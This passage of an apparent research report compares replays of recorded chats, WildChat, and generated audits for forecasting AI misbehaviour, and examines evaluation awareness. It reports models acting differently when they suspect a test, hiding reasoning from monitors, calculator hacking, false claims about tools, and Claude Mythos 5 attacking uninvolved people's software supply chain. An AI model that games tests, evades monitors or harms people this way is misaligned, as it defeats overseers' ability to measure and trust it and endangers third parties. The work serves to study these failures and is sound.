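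The GPT-5.6 report also compares replays by dividing the new model's simulated rate by the current model's on the same prefixes, which cancels out any bias that affects both models equally. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) makes the same comparison on 54,218 coding tasks from OpenAI's own staff. The judge flagged 34 of GPT-6 Astra's replies for serious misbehaviour and 73 of its predecessor's, a difference too large to attribute to chance. Such comparisons are stronger evidence of which model behaves worse than of how often either one misbehaves. They can still fail if a bias affects only one model. For example, a faulty browser in the replay could hide calculator hacking in a model prone to it without changing the result for a model that isn't.

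### Representative and selected conversations

The 12 to 7 result compares a random sample of recorded conversations with a selection of difficult ones. The Challenging Prompts also came from real ChatGPT conversations, which OpenAI had chosen because earlier models had misbehaved in them, so the result doesn't show that recorded conversations are better than generated ones.

How prompts are selected has a large effect on the measured rates. GPT-5.4 produced harassing content in 21% of its replies to the relevant Challenging Prompts, but in only 63.4 of every 100,000 replies in real use, about 330 times less often. To estimate real-use rates from Challenging Prompts results, Williams and colleagues fitted a line for each category through the results of three earlier models. Three points are very few for fitting a line. GPT-5.4 passed every Challenging Prompt about non-violent crime, and the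 line converted this result into a forecast of 0.7 cases per 100,000 replies. The real rate was 11.4, and replay had forecast 12.0.

Difficult prompts are still useful for studying how a model fails. A tester who wants 21 examples of harassment from GPT-5.4 needs about 100 of the difficult prompts, or about 33,000 random ones. OpenAI says its replays can't be expected to measure faults that occur less than once in 200,000 messages, so it still looks for rare and severe faults with tests designed to provoke them.

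To test whether recorded conversations forecast better than generated ones, a team would need a language model to write prefixes with the same mix of topics and lengths as the recorded ones. The new model would answer both sets, and the team would compare each forecast with the rates observed after release. Williams and colleagues compared replays with artificial tests, but only on whether models recognise that they are being tested.

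### The fixed history

Every replay starts from a history that an older model helped to write, and it ends before the user can respond. Suppose a new refund agent wrongly promises a refund in 1% of its replies when it has made no earlier false promise. Once it has made one, it repeats the promise in its next reply 60% of the time. If the old agent never made false promises, replaying its conversations to test the new agent's second reply will give a rate of 1%. In real use, 1% of the new agent's conversations already contain a false promise before the second reply, so the rate for second replies is 0.99 × 1% + 0.01 × 60%, or about 1.6%. The gap widens in longer conversations because the new agent has more chances to make the first mistake.

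The prefix error partly measures this problem. Prefixes from GPT-5.4's own conversations contain its earlier replies and real users' reactions to them, which prefixes from GPT-5.2's conversations lack. For these two models, this difference never changed a fault's rate by more than a factor of about 2.5. Using another model's history therefore caused less error than an inaccurate environment, at least between two versions of the same product released a few months apart. Williams and colleagues warn against assuming that the method would work as well for a model with very different abilities.

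The forecast for emotional reliance may show a limit of reusing conversation history. Encouraging a user to depend on the chatbot was three times as common in real use as in the replay, and this fault seems likely to develop over several exchanges. The reused history could explain much of the gap, but not all of it if prefix error never exceeded 2.5.

Replaying one reply at a time also gives no success rate for whole conversations. If 1% of replies contain a fault and every conversation has 20 replies, the share of conversations with at least one fault could be anywhere from 1%, if every reply in the faulty conversations is bad, to 20%, if no conversation has more than one bad reply. A shop would want to know where in that range the share falls, but a sample of single replies can't show it.

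A simulated user could continue the conversation, but would introduce its own inaccuracies. Williams and colleagues simulated several turns in preliminary experiments and didn't find that this meaningfully improved their estimates, possibly because they were counting faults in individual replies. Their result doesn't show that a single reply would be enough to tell whether Mei gets her refund.

### WildChat as a substitute for private logs

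Researchers outside OpenAI can't replay ChatGPT's private logs, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of people's conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write a new final reply to 100,000 WildChat conversations, then compared how often each fault appeared in these replies with how often it appeared in real use. The WildChat estimates were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for estimates from recent ChatGPT conversations.

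WildChat was also fairly weak for comparing similar models. Predictions based on it correctly identified which of two models would do better 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Three models form only three pairs, so the team presumably counted each fault separately. An outside group using WildChat to choose between two of these models on a given fault would therefore be wrong more than a third of the time.

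*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) studied WildChat as a substitute in more detail, using five OpenAI models and 19 faults. The correlation between fault rates on WildChat and real-world rates was 0.65. For 95% of the predictions, the error was below a factor of about 11. That is accurate enough to tell a common fault from a very rare one, but not to estimate how many users a fault will affect. The predictions were worst for faults connected with tools and longer tasks, which WildChat users rarely asked for.

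Even so, the old conversations worked surprisingly well. GPT-5.1 engaged in calculator hacking about as often in response to WildChat messages as in real use, although people wrote those messages at least a year before the model existed. One reason may be that many WildChat conversations are short, so older models had little chance to distort them. About 67% of the conversations that Sheahan and Carroll sampled had no more than two user messages, and if there is only one, the new model answers it without any earlier replies from GPT-3.5 or GPT-4.

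Outside testers are also at a disadvantage because they usually can't read a model's private reasoning. The judge identifies faults like fabricated facts partly by checking whether that reasoning contradicts the model's answer. When Williams and colleagues hid the reasoning from the judge, the average error for misaligned behaviours in the WildChat replays rose from 2.5 to 3.1, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. Sheahan and Carroll found a similar small increase overall, but the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled.

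### Petri, a generated audit

WildChat replays can also be compared with a test whose human turns are all generated. In October 2025, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released Petri, a tool that tests models in invented situations. A researcher writes a short "seed instruction", such as a request to find out whether a model will report wrongdoing at the company where it works. A language model called the auditor then plans a scenario and acts it out, writing the background instructions, the user's messages and made-up results for any tools the tested model uses. The auditor reacts to what the tested model does, and can return to an earlier point in the conversation to try another approach. Finally, an LLM judge scores the transcript for behaviours such as deception and flattery.

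Petri therefore tests a model interactively in generated conversations, while a WildChat replay is a static test on recorded ones. With Petri, researchers can create situations that would rarely appear in a log and change one detail at a time. In the whistleblowing scenarios, Anthropic's researchers replaced the wrongdoing with something explicitly harmless, such as putting sugar in sweets, and some models still tried to report it.

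This freedom means the scores don't estimate how often a behaviour occurs in real use. In the version described in Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), two auditor models each run 181 seed instructions on every tested model, and three judges score each of the model's 362 transcripts. The average deception score depends on how many of the 181 instructions give a model an opportunity to deceive, a number Anthropic describes as largely arbitrary. Doubling that number could raise every model's score without any change in the models. The scores are therefore meaningful mainly for comparing models.

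Sheahan and Carroll collected replies from 15 models made by four companies to 10,000 WildChat prompts, and asked GPT-5.4 Thinking whether each reply contained anything it considered misaligned. They compared the resulting ranking of models with Petri scores from a chart that Jan Leike had published in January 2026. For the 11 models in both sets, the rank correlation was 0.973, and 53 of the 55 pairs of models were in the same order. If there were no ties, moving a single model two places would make the rankings identical.

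Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations for the agreement between the two tests, but don't know which is right. Ordinary conversations may reveal a general tendency to behave safely that also governs what a model does in Petri's high-stakes scenarios. If so, replaying everyday requests would be an easy way to learn something about serious misbehaviour. Alternatively, Petri's overall score may depend largely on common failings, such as making things up or complying too readily with requests. Both tests would then be measuring the general quality of a model's behaviour, and their agreement would provide little evidence about rare and dangerous acts.

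The second seems more likely. A single reply to a short request from 2023 gives a model almost no opportunity to resist being shut down or evade its overseers. Newer models also tend to do better on both tests, so the tests could rank old and new models similarly even if they measured quite different things. This may be why WildChat matched Petri on 96% of pairs but matched real use on only 63.9% of comparisons between successive GPT-5 models. The 96% comes from overall scores for models of different ages and makers, while the GPT-5 models were much harder to tell apart.

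Some points on Leike's chart had no labels, so Sheahan and Carroll used release dates to infer which models they represented. Their judge was an OpenAI model, which may have favoured other OpenAI models. Another judge, o3, ranked the 15 models almost identically when the WildChat test was repeated, but o3 is also from OpenAI and could share any such bias. There were no real-use rates for the other companies' models, so neither ranking of them could be checked against real use.

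Researchers could test the two explanations by recalculating the Petri ranking with only its high-stakes behaviours, such as self-preservation, and only models released within a few months of each other. If WildChat still produced nearly the same order, the first explanation would become much more plausible.

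## Can the model tell that it is being tested?

Scores from generated tests such as Petri can also be misleading if the model recognizes that it is being tested and behaves differently. Researchers call this recognition "evaluation awareness". Recorded conversations should have an advantage here because real users wrote them for their own reasons, whereas an invented scenario may look staged.

Suppose a shop's refund agent A promises refunds that the shop's policy forbids in 10% of the conversations it classifies as real, but in only 2% of those it classifies as tests. It classifies 90% of the shop's generated test conversations correctly and mistakes 5% of real conversations for tests. Its fault rate is then 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 10% = 2.8% in the test and 0.05 × 2% + 0.95 × 10% = 9.6% in use. Agent B makes forbidden promises in 5% of conversations of either kind. The shop would choose A based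 on the test, although B would make fewer forbidden promises to real customers. Adding more test conversations of the same kind wouldn't help, because A would classify most of those as tests too.

Recognition does no harm by itself. If A spotted every test and behaved exactly as it does with customers, its score would be accurate.

### Recognising, mentioning and acting

Evaluation awareness takes three forms, and researchers measure each one differently. A model may be able to identify a test when asked, it may raise the possibility unprompted in its written reasoning, and it may act on the belief, for example by following a rule it would otherwise break.

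A high rate on one measure doesn't imply a high rate on the others. An office worker may always answer correctly when asked whether an email is a security drill, yet never wonder about it unprompted. Only the third form, in which the model acts on its suspicion, changes a score. It is also the hardest to measure, because the tester has to know what the model would have done without the suspicion.

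### OpenAI's experiment with GPT-5.2

Needham, Edkins and colleagues had already reported the first form in *Large language models often know when they are being evaluated* (2025). Williams and colleagues used the same kind of measure to test whether replaying real conversations, which they do to forecast faults, avoids the problem.

The conversations came from real ChatGPT use, replays and six groups of traditional tests, and GPT-5.2 wrote every reply. A separate copy of GPT-5.2 then read each whole conversation and classed it as real use or a test. Two monitors also read the reasoning that GPT-5.2 had written before replying. One looked for explicit statements that GPT-5.2 was in an alignment test, which checks whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The other looked for any reasoning about oversight, which OpenAI calls metagaming, such as what a grader would like or whether misbehaviour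 would be caught.

| Material | Approximate number | Classed as a test when asked | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Reasoning about oversight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT conversations | 300,000 | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replays | 224,000 | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Scenarios that tempt the model to scheme | 10,000 | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tasks that tempt the model to cheat | 1,000 | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
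| SWE-Bench (coding) | 3,000 | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 1,000 | 99.93% | 0% | 1.46% |
| OpenAI-Proof QA (questions) | 360 | 98.89% | 0% | 0.84% |
| MonorepoBench (coding) | 809 | 99.51% | 0% | 16.91% |

(For mentions of an alignment test, the replay sample was about 300,000.)

The mathematics results show that the forms can differ widely. The detector identified almost every AIME run as a test, but GPT-5.2 reasoned about oversight in fewer than 2% of those runs while solving the problems.

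The replays looked slightly less like tests than real conversations did on all three measures. GPT-5.2 mentioned an alignment test in roughly 54 real conversations and 21 replays, out of about 300,000 each, far too few to distort most forecasts. When the detector labeled real conversations as tests, the users were often trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with school assignments. Some of these labels were arguably right, since a user who gives a chatbot a riddle to see whether it can solve it is testing it.

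### What gave the tests away

The replays were an easy case because GPT-5.2 was continuing its own conversations. In a forecast, the new model continues an older model's conversations and might notice that the earlier replies don't sound like its own. This experiment can't measure how often that happens.

When Williams and colleagues read the reasoning behind the detector's figures of 98.9% to 100% for traditional tests, they found that the detector relied largely on obvious features of format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py, which don't show that a language model wrote the text. OpenAI describes SWE-Bench and MonorepoBench as mostly synthetic, but SWE-Bench takes its tasks from problems reported in real software projects, and the AIME is a competition for school students. The detector recognised SWE-Bench and the AIME about as reliably as the staged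 scenarios, so questions that people wrote for other people can also be easy to recognise as tests.

The experiment compares chats with exams, coding tasks and staged temptations. None of its six groups consisted of ordinary chats in which a language model played the user, so it can't isolate the effect of generating a chat instead of recording one.

OpenAI could partly answer this question with material it already has. It says many of its traditional evaluations come from real use and so avoid the recognition problem. The Challenging Prompts are an example, but they weren't among the six groups. If the detector classed them as tests much more often than random conversations, selecting difficult conversations would be enough to make a test recognisable, even if real users wrote every word.

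A direct comparison would start with a few thousand recorded chats. For each one, a language model would write a counterpart with the same topic and number of turns, and messages of similar length. The tested model would write the last reply in both, and a detector would judge separately whether each chat was a test. A third version, in which a language model reworded the recorded user's messages but kept their content, would show whether the detector picked out generated chats by style or substance. If the detector classed 5.4% of recorded chats as tests, about 3,600 chats of each kind would give an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 7% in generated chats. The experiment should include long chats, because a simulated user who is always clear and never leaves may start to seem suspicious only after many messages.

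Generated chats would probably be easier to recognise as tests than recorded ones, given how much the two differ in style and behaviour. But the gap could be small, because the detector would be given one chat at a time and many real people write politely and in full sentences.

### Simulated tools

An agent can also recognise a test from its surroundings. If it searches a shop's database and finds three customers called John Smith with consecutive order numbers, it may conclude that the shop is fake.

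Williams and colleagues studied this problem with about 120,000 coding sessions in which OpenAI staff had used GPT-5.4. They had GPT-5.5 redo the final turn. Running an unreleased model on live systems could cause the harm the test was meant to predict, so another language model simulated the results of GPT-5.5's commands. A GPT-5.4 judge then saw the shared opening of a session with two endings, one real and one simulated, and had to pick the real one.

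At first, the judge picked the simulated ending only 11.6% of the time. The team then gave the tool simulator the original session, the code as it was at the time, a database of past tool calls and their results, and read-only access to network services. The simulator could also run some commands on the code instead of predicting their output. With these changes, the judge picked the simulated ending 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

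The judge wasn't easy to fool, since the team alternated between improving its instructions and the simulator's over eight rounds. When GPT-5.4 itself redid the sessions with simulated tools, its rates of misbehaviour were also close to those in real use. This is good evidence that simulated environments can be hard to recognise, at least for GPT-5.4. However, the staff's requests were real, and the simulator could copy results from the original session. Its realism came largely from this recorded material, which wouldn't exist for an entirely invented company. The original session also becomes less useful when the new model takes different actions from the old one.

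Ivanov, who designs tests for scheming, makes a more optimistic claim about purpose-built tests. He says he made his LURE evaluations indistinguishable from real usage data. If other teams can confirm this with newer models, a test wouldn't need to replay real conversations to go undetected.

### Newer models

GPT-5.2's low rate of unprompted mentions may not hold for its successors. In December 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute described its pre-release tests of models in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). In 96% of runs of one test, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's findings. GPT-5.2 explicitly mentioned an alignment test in 26.8% of the scheming scenarios.

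These two figures come from different tests and different measures, so the increase isn't necessarily as large as it looks. Considering the possibility of being tested is also weaker than concluding that it is happening. And without a figure for ordinary conversations, we can't tell how much of the 96% is a response to that particular test. If the model considered the possibility just as often in ordinary conversations, the 96% wouldn't show that it can tell tests from real use.

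Low rates of test mentions in models' written reasoning are also becoming harder to interpret. 凤凰网科技 also reports that recent models are better than earlier ones at leaving a topic out of their written reasoning when told to, and that OpenAI's agents write noticeably less reasoning once they know a monitor is watching. A model could therefore suspect a test without mentioning it. *eval related prompt cues predicted refusal shifts across 32k*, an individual researcher's analysis of about 32,000 runs by six models, is consistent with this. Test-like wording in the prompt predicted shifts in a model's refusals more reliably than any mention of a test in its reasoning, although the evidence is only correlational.

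### Does suspicion change behaviour?

Sometimes it can, and the effect on its behaviour varies. AGeneral worry is that a model behaves better when it thinks it is being checked. Gravity7's essay *The Evaluative Other* reports that OpenAI and Apollo Research found in 2025 that a model's reasoning about being evaluated reduced its covert actions. But the essay also describes a 2026 Google DeepMind finding that Gemini didn't reliably behave better in scenarios it recognised as artificial. When it took a scenario for a puzzle or a hacking contest, it acted unethically more often, apparently because it thought that was the solution.

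A model's behaviour may depend more on what it believes a test is for than on whether it believes it is being tested. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) examined this with agents that met warnings, restrictions or obstacles during long tasks. All six models handled these situations less well in evaluations than in comparable real use, so the tests made them look worse than they were. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation measured substantially raised its success rate when the stated purpose was correct and substantially lowered it when the stated purpose was wrong.

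An experiment on Claude Fable 5.2 may be compatible with this result, although it seems at first to contradict it. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave the model a task with a tempting shortcut. Adding a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour reduced the share of runs in which the model took the shortcut from 34% to 7%. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the share fell only from 57% to 53%. But the added line also hints at the test's purpose, since an agent told that its behaviour is being measured can guess that cheating will count against it. peralice calls the work tentative, and it covers a single task with wording chosen because it had seemed the most revealing in earlier experiments.

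In 43% of Anthropic's own audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, an investigator linked the model's awareness of being tested to a concrete choice, based on readings of its internal activity. The figure for the earlier Opus 5 was 32%. cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that these percentages don't show how large the effect was or whether the model behaved better or worse. A tester needs to know both to correct a score.

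Models can also make the opposite mistake and treat real people as part of a test. During a security evaluation in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack the software supply chain of people uninvolved in the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), and the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. That belief may not have caused the attacks, because the model also attacked frequently in situations where it said, when asked directly, that real people would be harmed. The researchers advise testers to take bad behaviour seriously even if the model says it thought nothing was real.

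Nearly all of this evidence concerns agents doing long tasks, so it is a poor guide to ordinary chat. A shop could test its refund agent by running the same conversations with and without a sentence announcing a test, and again with sentences stating different purposes for the test. A large change in the agent's score would show that its beliefs about the test affect how it performs. No change would be harder to interpret, because the agent may already have recognized the test without the announcement. To rule that out, the shop would have to compare the agent's fault rate in the test with its rate on similar requests from real customers.

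## Which people, uses and failures each kind of test covers

Even if a model can't recognise a test, its score is evidence only about the kinds of situation the test contains. Recorded and generated conversations tend to leave out different people and problems, and a set that is complete in one respect can have large gaps in another.

### Three meanings of coverage

Good coverage can mean that a test matches how often each situation occurs in real use, or that it includes every kind of situation, however rare. It can also mean that the test has enough examples of a rare situation to measure how well the model handles it.

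Suppose 90% of a shop's chats are about refunds, 9.97% are about exchanges, and 0.03% are about an order placed by someone who has since died. A random sample of 500 chats would roughly match these proportions, but would have an 86% chance of including no chats about deaths. Ten chats of each kind would cover all three, but a third of the test would be about deaths, and ten chats are too few to tell a 5% failure rate from a 20% one. Four hundred chats about deaths would measure the failure rate on those chats to within about four points, but would leave out refunds and exchanges, which make up nearly all of the shop's chats.

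A random sample of logged conversations reflects how common each kind of conversation is, at least for the people and period in the log. A test designer can generate as many synthetic conversations about a particular subject, such as a death, as the test needs, but only after thinking to include that subject.

### How many conversations a rare fault needs

If a fault occurs in a share p of conversations, the chance of seeing it at least once in n conversations is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Sheahan and Carroll replayed about 100,000 WildChat conversations, which gave them a 95% chance of seeing a fault that occurs in about one in 33,000 conversations.

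| How often the fault occurs | Chance of seeing it in 10,000 conversations | In 100,000 | In 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.003% | 26% | 95% | Over 99.9% |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.1% | 1% | 9.5% |

To have a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs with probability p in each conversation, a test needs about 3/p conversations. The last row is Williams and colleagues' example of a catastrophic failure that a replay would probably miss, and it would take about 30 million conversations. But ChatGPT's users send over 2.5 billion messages a day, according to United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*, so a failure triggered by one message in 10 million would still occur about 250 times a day.

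It is also much easier to see a fault once than to measure its rate. If a fault occurs in 0.003% of conversations, a tester expects three cases in 100,000 but could easily get one or six. Estimating the rate to within about 20% takes roughly 100 cases, which would require more than three million conversations. If an LLM judge also wrongly flags one harmless reply in 10,000, the tester who ran 100,000 conversations will have about ten false alarms to sort from the three real cases.

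A targeted test needs far fewer conversations. Suppose the shop's agent reveals a dead customer's private details in 10% of chats about a death. Since those chats are 0.03% of the total, the fault occurs in 0.003% of all chats. A tester who generates only chats about deaths has a 95% chance of seeing it within 29 conversations. But the result would be the same if such chats made up 3% of the total and the fault were a hundred times as common, so the tester needs the shop's log to know how often it occurs overall. The simulated customers also may not write the way bereaved people do, in which case the fault rate in the test could differ from the rate in real chats.

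Williams and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches by oversampling conversations that are likely to go wrong, then correcting for the bias. If the shop has a million chats, for example, it could replay all 300 about deaths and 10,000 of the others, and weight each group by its share of the log. It would expect to see the fault about 30 times. This works only if someone already suspects where the fault is or has a good way to find such conversations. OpenAI's LASER method combines simple classifiers with reasoning models to look for useful test data.

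A fault can also be rare because the model seldom gives a bad reply, even in a familiar situation. In *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, Pernice and Aranguri estimated how often the small model Qwen 3 4B behaves harmfully by blending it with a less safe version of itself. Their method needs a thirtieth as many samples as ordinary testing to test a known prompt, but it doesn't show which prompts are missing.

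### What logs leave out

A log contains only what its owner keeps and is willing to use. Williams and colleagues excluded business accounts, temporary chats, attachments and people who had opted out. They also excluded OpenAI's employees, its coding agent Codex, and the API, which other companies use to build OpenAI's models into their products. A shop's refund agent would normally use the API, so even 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations may contain none like Mei's.

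Williams and colleagues say that their estimates best represent this filtered subset of use. They don't report how fault rates differ outside it, where they could be higher or lower. For example, when someone uploads a contract, the model can check its answer against the text, but it can also misquote the text.

Private matters are probably under-represented in public logs. Sheahan and Carroll expected people to keep sensitive conversations out of WildChat because its users knew that researchers might publish what they typed. They didn't measure this, and some sensitive subjects seem to be over-represented. Zhao and colleagues found that 10.46% of WildChat's user messages were flagged as toxic by at least one of two automatic filters. Of the messages that one of these filters flagged, 88.5% were sexual. Zhao and colleagues suspect that the chatbots' anonymity attracted people who wanted such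 conversations. WildChat could therefore have too much sexual content but too little of other sensitive material, such as tax returns, which people may be unwilling to share even anonymously.

Researchers can also ask people for their existing chats. For *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), participants used their right under European data protection law to request their ChatGPT histories, then donated them. When they wrote their messages, they didn't know a researcher would read them, so they had one less reason to hold back. But people still choose whether to donate, and those with the most to hide are presumably the least likely to.

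### WildChat compared with current use

WildChat includes 68 languages, but 53% of its turns are in English, 13% in Chinese and 12% in Russian. About 30% of its users were in Russia, China or Hong Kong, probably because OpenAI didn't offer ChatGPT there. Zhao and colleagues list nine user locations, none of them in Africa, South Asia or Latin America.

*How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), a study of conversations from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, suggests what such a log might miss. Personal matters accounted for 55% to 64% of conversations in each country, and health and wellness was a leading subject in all four. Other common subjects differed by country. Pakistani users often asked about religion or for translation between Urdu and English, Nigerians asked about current affairs and creative writing, and Brazilians wanted help with self-reflection. Ways to earn money online were among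 the top five work subjects in every country except Nigeria.

WildChat's conversations are also mostly short, and 3% of those in Sheahan and Carroll's sample consisted of a single greeting. Almost any model can answer "hello", so about 3,000 of their 100,000 replays probably revealed very little.

The mix of subjects also differs from ChatGPT's. In a sample of English conversations, Zhao and colleagues classed 61.9% of opening requests as creative writing or help with writing. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues found in *How People Use ChatGPT* (an earlier study with the same title as the four-country one) that practical guidance, seeking information and writing together made up nearly 80% of ChatGPT conversations. United Nations University's summary of that study puts guidance at about 29%, and reports that information seeking had grown from 14% to 24% while writing had fallen from 36%.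 Because these shares change, a log that matched ChatGPT's mix one year could be inaccurate the next.

These two studies sorted requests differently, so their percentages aren't directly comparable. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) applied OpenAI's categories to WildChat's Australian conversations. Practical guidance made up 14.7% of them, compared with 28.8% of ChatGPT use worldwide. Writing and self-expression were more common in the Australian conversations. Some of these differences may reflect the country or changes over time rather than WildChat's unusual users.

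WildChat's largest known weakness is agent work, in which a model uses tools or carries out a long task. Sheahan and Carroll linked six of the 19 model faults they studied to such work, including lying about tools, misrepresenting what the model has finished and promising to do something in the background. Predictions based on WildChat of how common these six faults are in ChatGPT had errors about 37 times as large as those for the other faults.

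That figure needs some care, because Sheahan and Carroll also report an average error of only 3.6-fold across all eight of their misalignment faults, six of which are the agent-linked ones. The two averages must have been calculated differently, and a few very large errors probably account for much of the 37. Predictions for the six agent-linked faults were also significantly worse on a second measure, which allows for chance in small counts, so the weakness is real. It may be more serious for products such as Codex, because the real rates came from ChatGPT, where agent work is less common.

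### Selecting hard prompts from a log

Since many recorded requests are too easy to distinguish good models from better ones, some benchmarks use only the difficult ones. Lin, Deng and colleagues (2024) built *WildBench* from WildChat. They removed user messages shorter than 10 tokens (words or pieces of words) or longer than 3,000. They also removed conversations with more than five exchanges, toxic conversations and anything not in English, and kept only the last conversation from each device. Three language models then rated the difficulty of each task, and the researchers dropped those that all three rated easy. They sampled 1,500 of the remaining tasks, roughly matching WildChat's mix of categories, such as coding and creative writing. Human reviewers helped reduce these to 1,024.

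WildBench keeps the balance between categories but changes which conversations they contain. The language filter alone excludes almost half of WildChat's turns. The minimum length excludes short messages such as a shopper's "I want my money back", although an agent that handles such messages badly will annoy many customers.

Arena-Hard is more selective. In *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024) took 200,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people put a question to two models and vote for the better answer. They removed duplicates, non-English prompts and conversations with more than one exchange, then grouped the remaining prompts into about 4,000 topics. GPT-4 Turbo checked each prompt for seven qualities, such as specificity, complexity and the need for technical accuracy, and gave it a point for each one it found. They discarded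 prompts with fewer than six points and topics that averaged below five, then took two prompts from each of 250 remaining topics.

Game development and mathematical proofs score highly on these criteria, while a topic called "Flirty Texting Strategies" doesn't. According to Lin and colleagues, more than 57% of Arena-Hard is coding and debugging. But only about 4% of ChatGPT messages are about computer programming.

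Even so, selecting prompts can make a test better at ranking models. Li and colleagues applied their selection method to WildChat and compared 250 selected prompts with 250 random ones, using an LLM judge for both. The confidence intervals of the two models' scores didn't overlap for 86.7% of model pairs on the selected prompts and 75.6% on the random ones. The rank correlation with people's votes on Chatbot Arena was 0.915 for the selected prompts and 0.455 for the random ones.

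The noise that easy prompts add can't fully explain the low correlation. The random prompts separated three quarters of the pairs with confidence, so they must have ranked a fair number of them differently from voters. More random prompts wouldn't fix this. The judge may be part of the problem, because when both answers are adequate, little besides length and formatting distinguishes them. Even on Arena-Hard's difficult prompts, telling a Llama model to give more detail raised its score from 44.5 to 53.5 before Li and colleagues corrected for style.

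The mix of tasks can also reverse a ranking. On AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which more than half of the tasks are requests for information, a specially trained Llama model with 8 billion parameters scored 44.7% and a standard one with 70 billion scored 34.4%. On WildBench, the larger model did better overall, but the two performed about equally on information and creative tasks. Lin and colleagues conclude that AlpacaEval underestimates the larger model, partly because of its choice of tasks. However, WildBench's overall ranking might mislead a company whose customers mainly ask for information.

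WildBench's scores correlate at up to 0.98 with Chatbot Arena ratings, compared with 0.91 for Arena-Hard. These figures cover only six models. The ratings also come only from Chatbot Arena's hard English prompts, so the correlations don't show what a tester misses by leaving out easy requests or other languages. A company can't use either benchmark to estimate how often a model will fail its customers.

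### ImpactBench

A test designer can start with a list of behaviours and write a situation for each, instead of taking situations from a log. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) draws 809 such behaviours, which it calls metrics, from 26 benchmarks and harm lists. Of these, 460 test whether a model does something helpful, such as encouraging users to think for themselves, and 349 test whether it avoids something harmful, such as discouraging users from seeing friends.

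A language model wrote three situations for each of 809 metrics and adapted each situation for a teenager and an adult. Testing ten models on all of them took 809 × 3 × 2 × 10 = 48,540 conversations. Claude Sonnet 5 played the user in every conversation, for up to six exchanges, and GPT-5.6 Luna judged the results.

The simulated users follow a plan that leads towards the behaviour being tested. In one example, a learner asks the model to choose between a design course and a programming course. The learner's third message might mention that the enrolment deadline is close, to test whether the model stops asking about the learner's interests and simply picks a course. Repeated runs of the same scenario differed in which of its goals they covered in 18.9% of comparisons without these planned moves, and in 6.1% with them. The plan makes comparisons between models fairer, but it does so by making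 the conversations less varied.

The models showed the desired helpful behaviour in 68.7% of the relevant conversations and avoided the harmful behaviour in 53.1%. The simulated users had instructions to persist and change tactics when a model deflected them, and the team's own reviewers rated the pressure as significant or extreme in 61 of 86 conversations. So the failure rates don't show how often chatbots fail in ordinary conversations, as Archiwaranguprok and colleagues warn.

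ImpactBench covers many kinds of situations but has few examples of each. Each model is tested in six conversations per metric, so a model that misbehaves 10% of the time has a 53% chance of not misbehaving in any of the six. Some of the reported differences between age groups are also based on very few cases. For example, the models claimed to have personal thoughts or feelings about the user ten percentage points more often with teenagers than with adults. Each metric has 30 conversations per age group, so that is a difference of three conversations.

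The overall scores depend on how many metrics each subject has. One harm list contributed 149 metrics, while another source contributed only six. On avoiding harm, GPT-5.6 Luna ranked second of the ten models when every conversation had equal weight, but fourth when every source had equal weight. Neither weighting is the correct one, because the metrics were not sampled from a population of real conversations.

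A situation can also be on the list without being tested properly. Outside experts made 33 assessments of whether the example conversations tested their metrics, answering yes in 20, no in three and unsure in ten.

### Are generated sets narrower?

Zhao and colleagues make the most direct comparison, between WildChat and five other collections. A language model wrote the prompts in one of these, Alpaca.

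| Collection | Who wrote the prompts | Languages | Mean prompt length in tokens | Standard deviation | User turns flagged as toxic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | A language model | 1 | 20 | 15 | 0.01% |
| Dolly | Experts | 1 | 110 | 261 | 0.00% |
| Open Assistant | Crowdsourced contributors | 11 | 33 | 70 | 0.53% |
| ShareGPT | ChatGPT users who shared their chats | 41 | 94 | 626 | 0.16% |
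| LMSYS-Chat-1M | Users of a public chatbot site | 65 | 70 | 143 | 3.08% |
| WildChat | Users of two free chatbots | 68 | 296 | 1,609 | 6.05% |

Alpaca, which a model generated, is much narrower than WildChat, but so is Dolly, which people wrote. Languages and toxicity differ mainly between prompts written for a dataset and prompts people typed because they wanted an answer. AlpacaEval, whose tasks come mostly from examples researchers wrote, has more than 20 recipe requests among its 805 tasks. ShareGPT has far fewer toxic messages than the other two chat logs, perhaps because people chose which conversations to share.

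Zhao and colleagues also trained a small Llama model on each collection and measured how well it predicted the opening prompts in the others. The version trained on WildChat came close to the best result on Alpaca and Dolly. On Open Assistant and ShareGPT, only the version trained on the collection being tested did better. WildChat therefore seems to contain most of what is in the other sets, along with a good deal that they lack.

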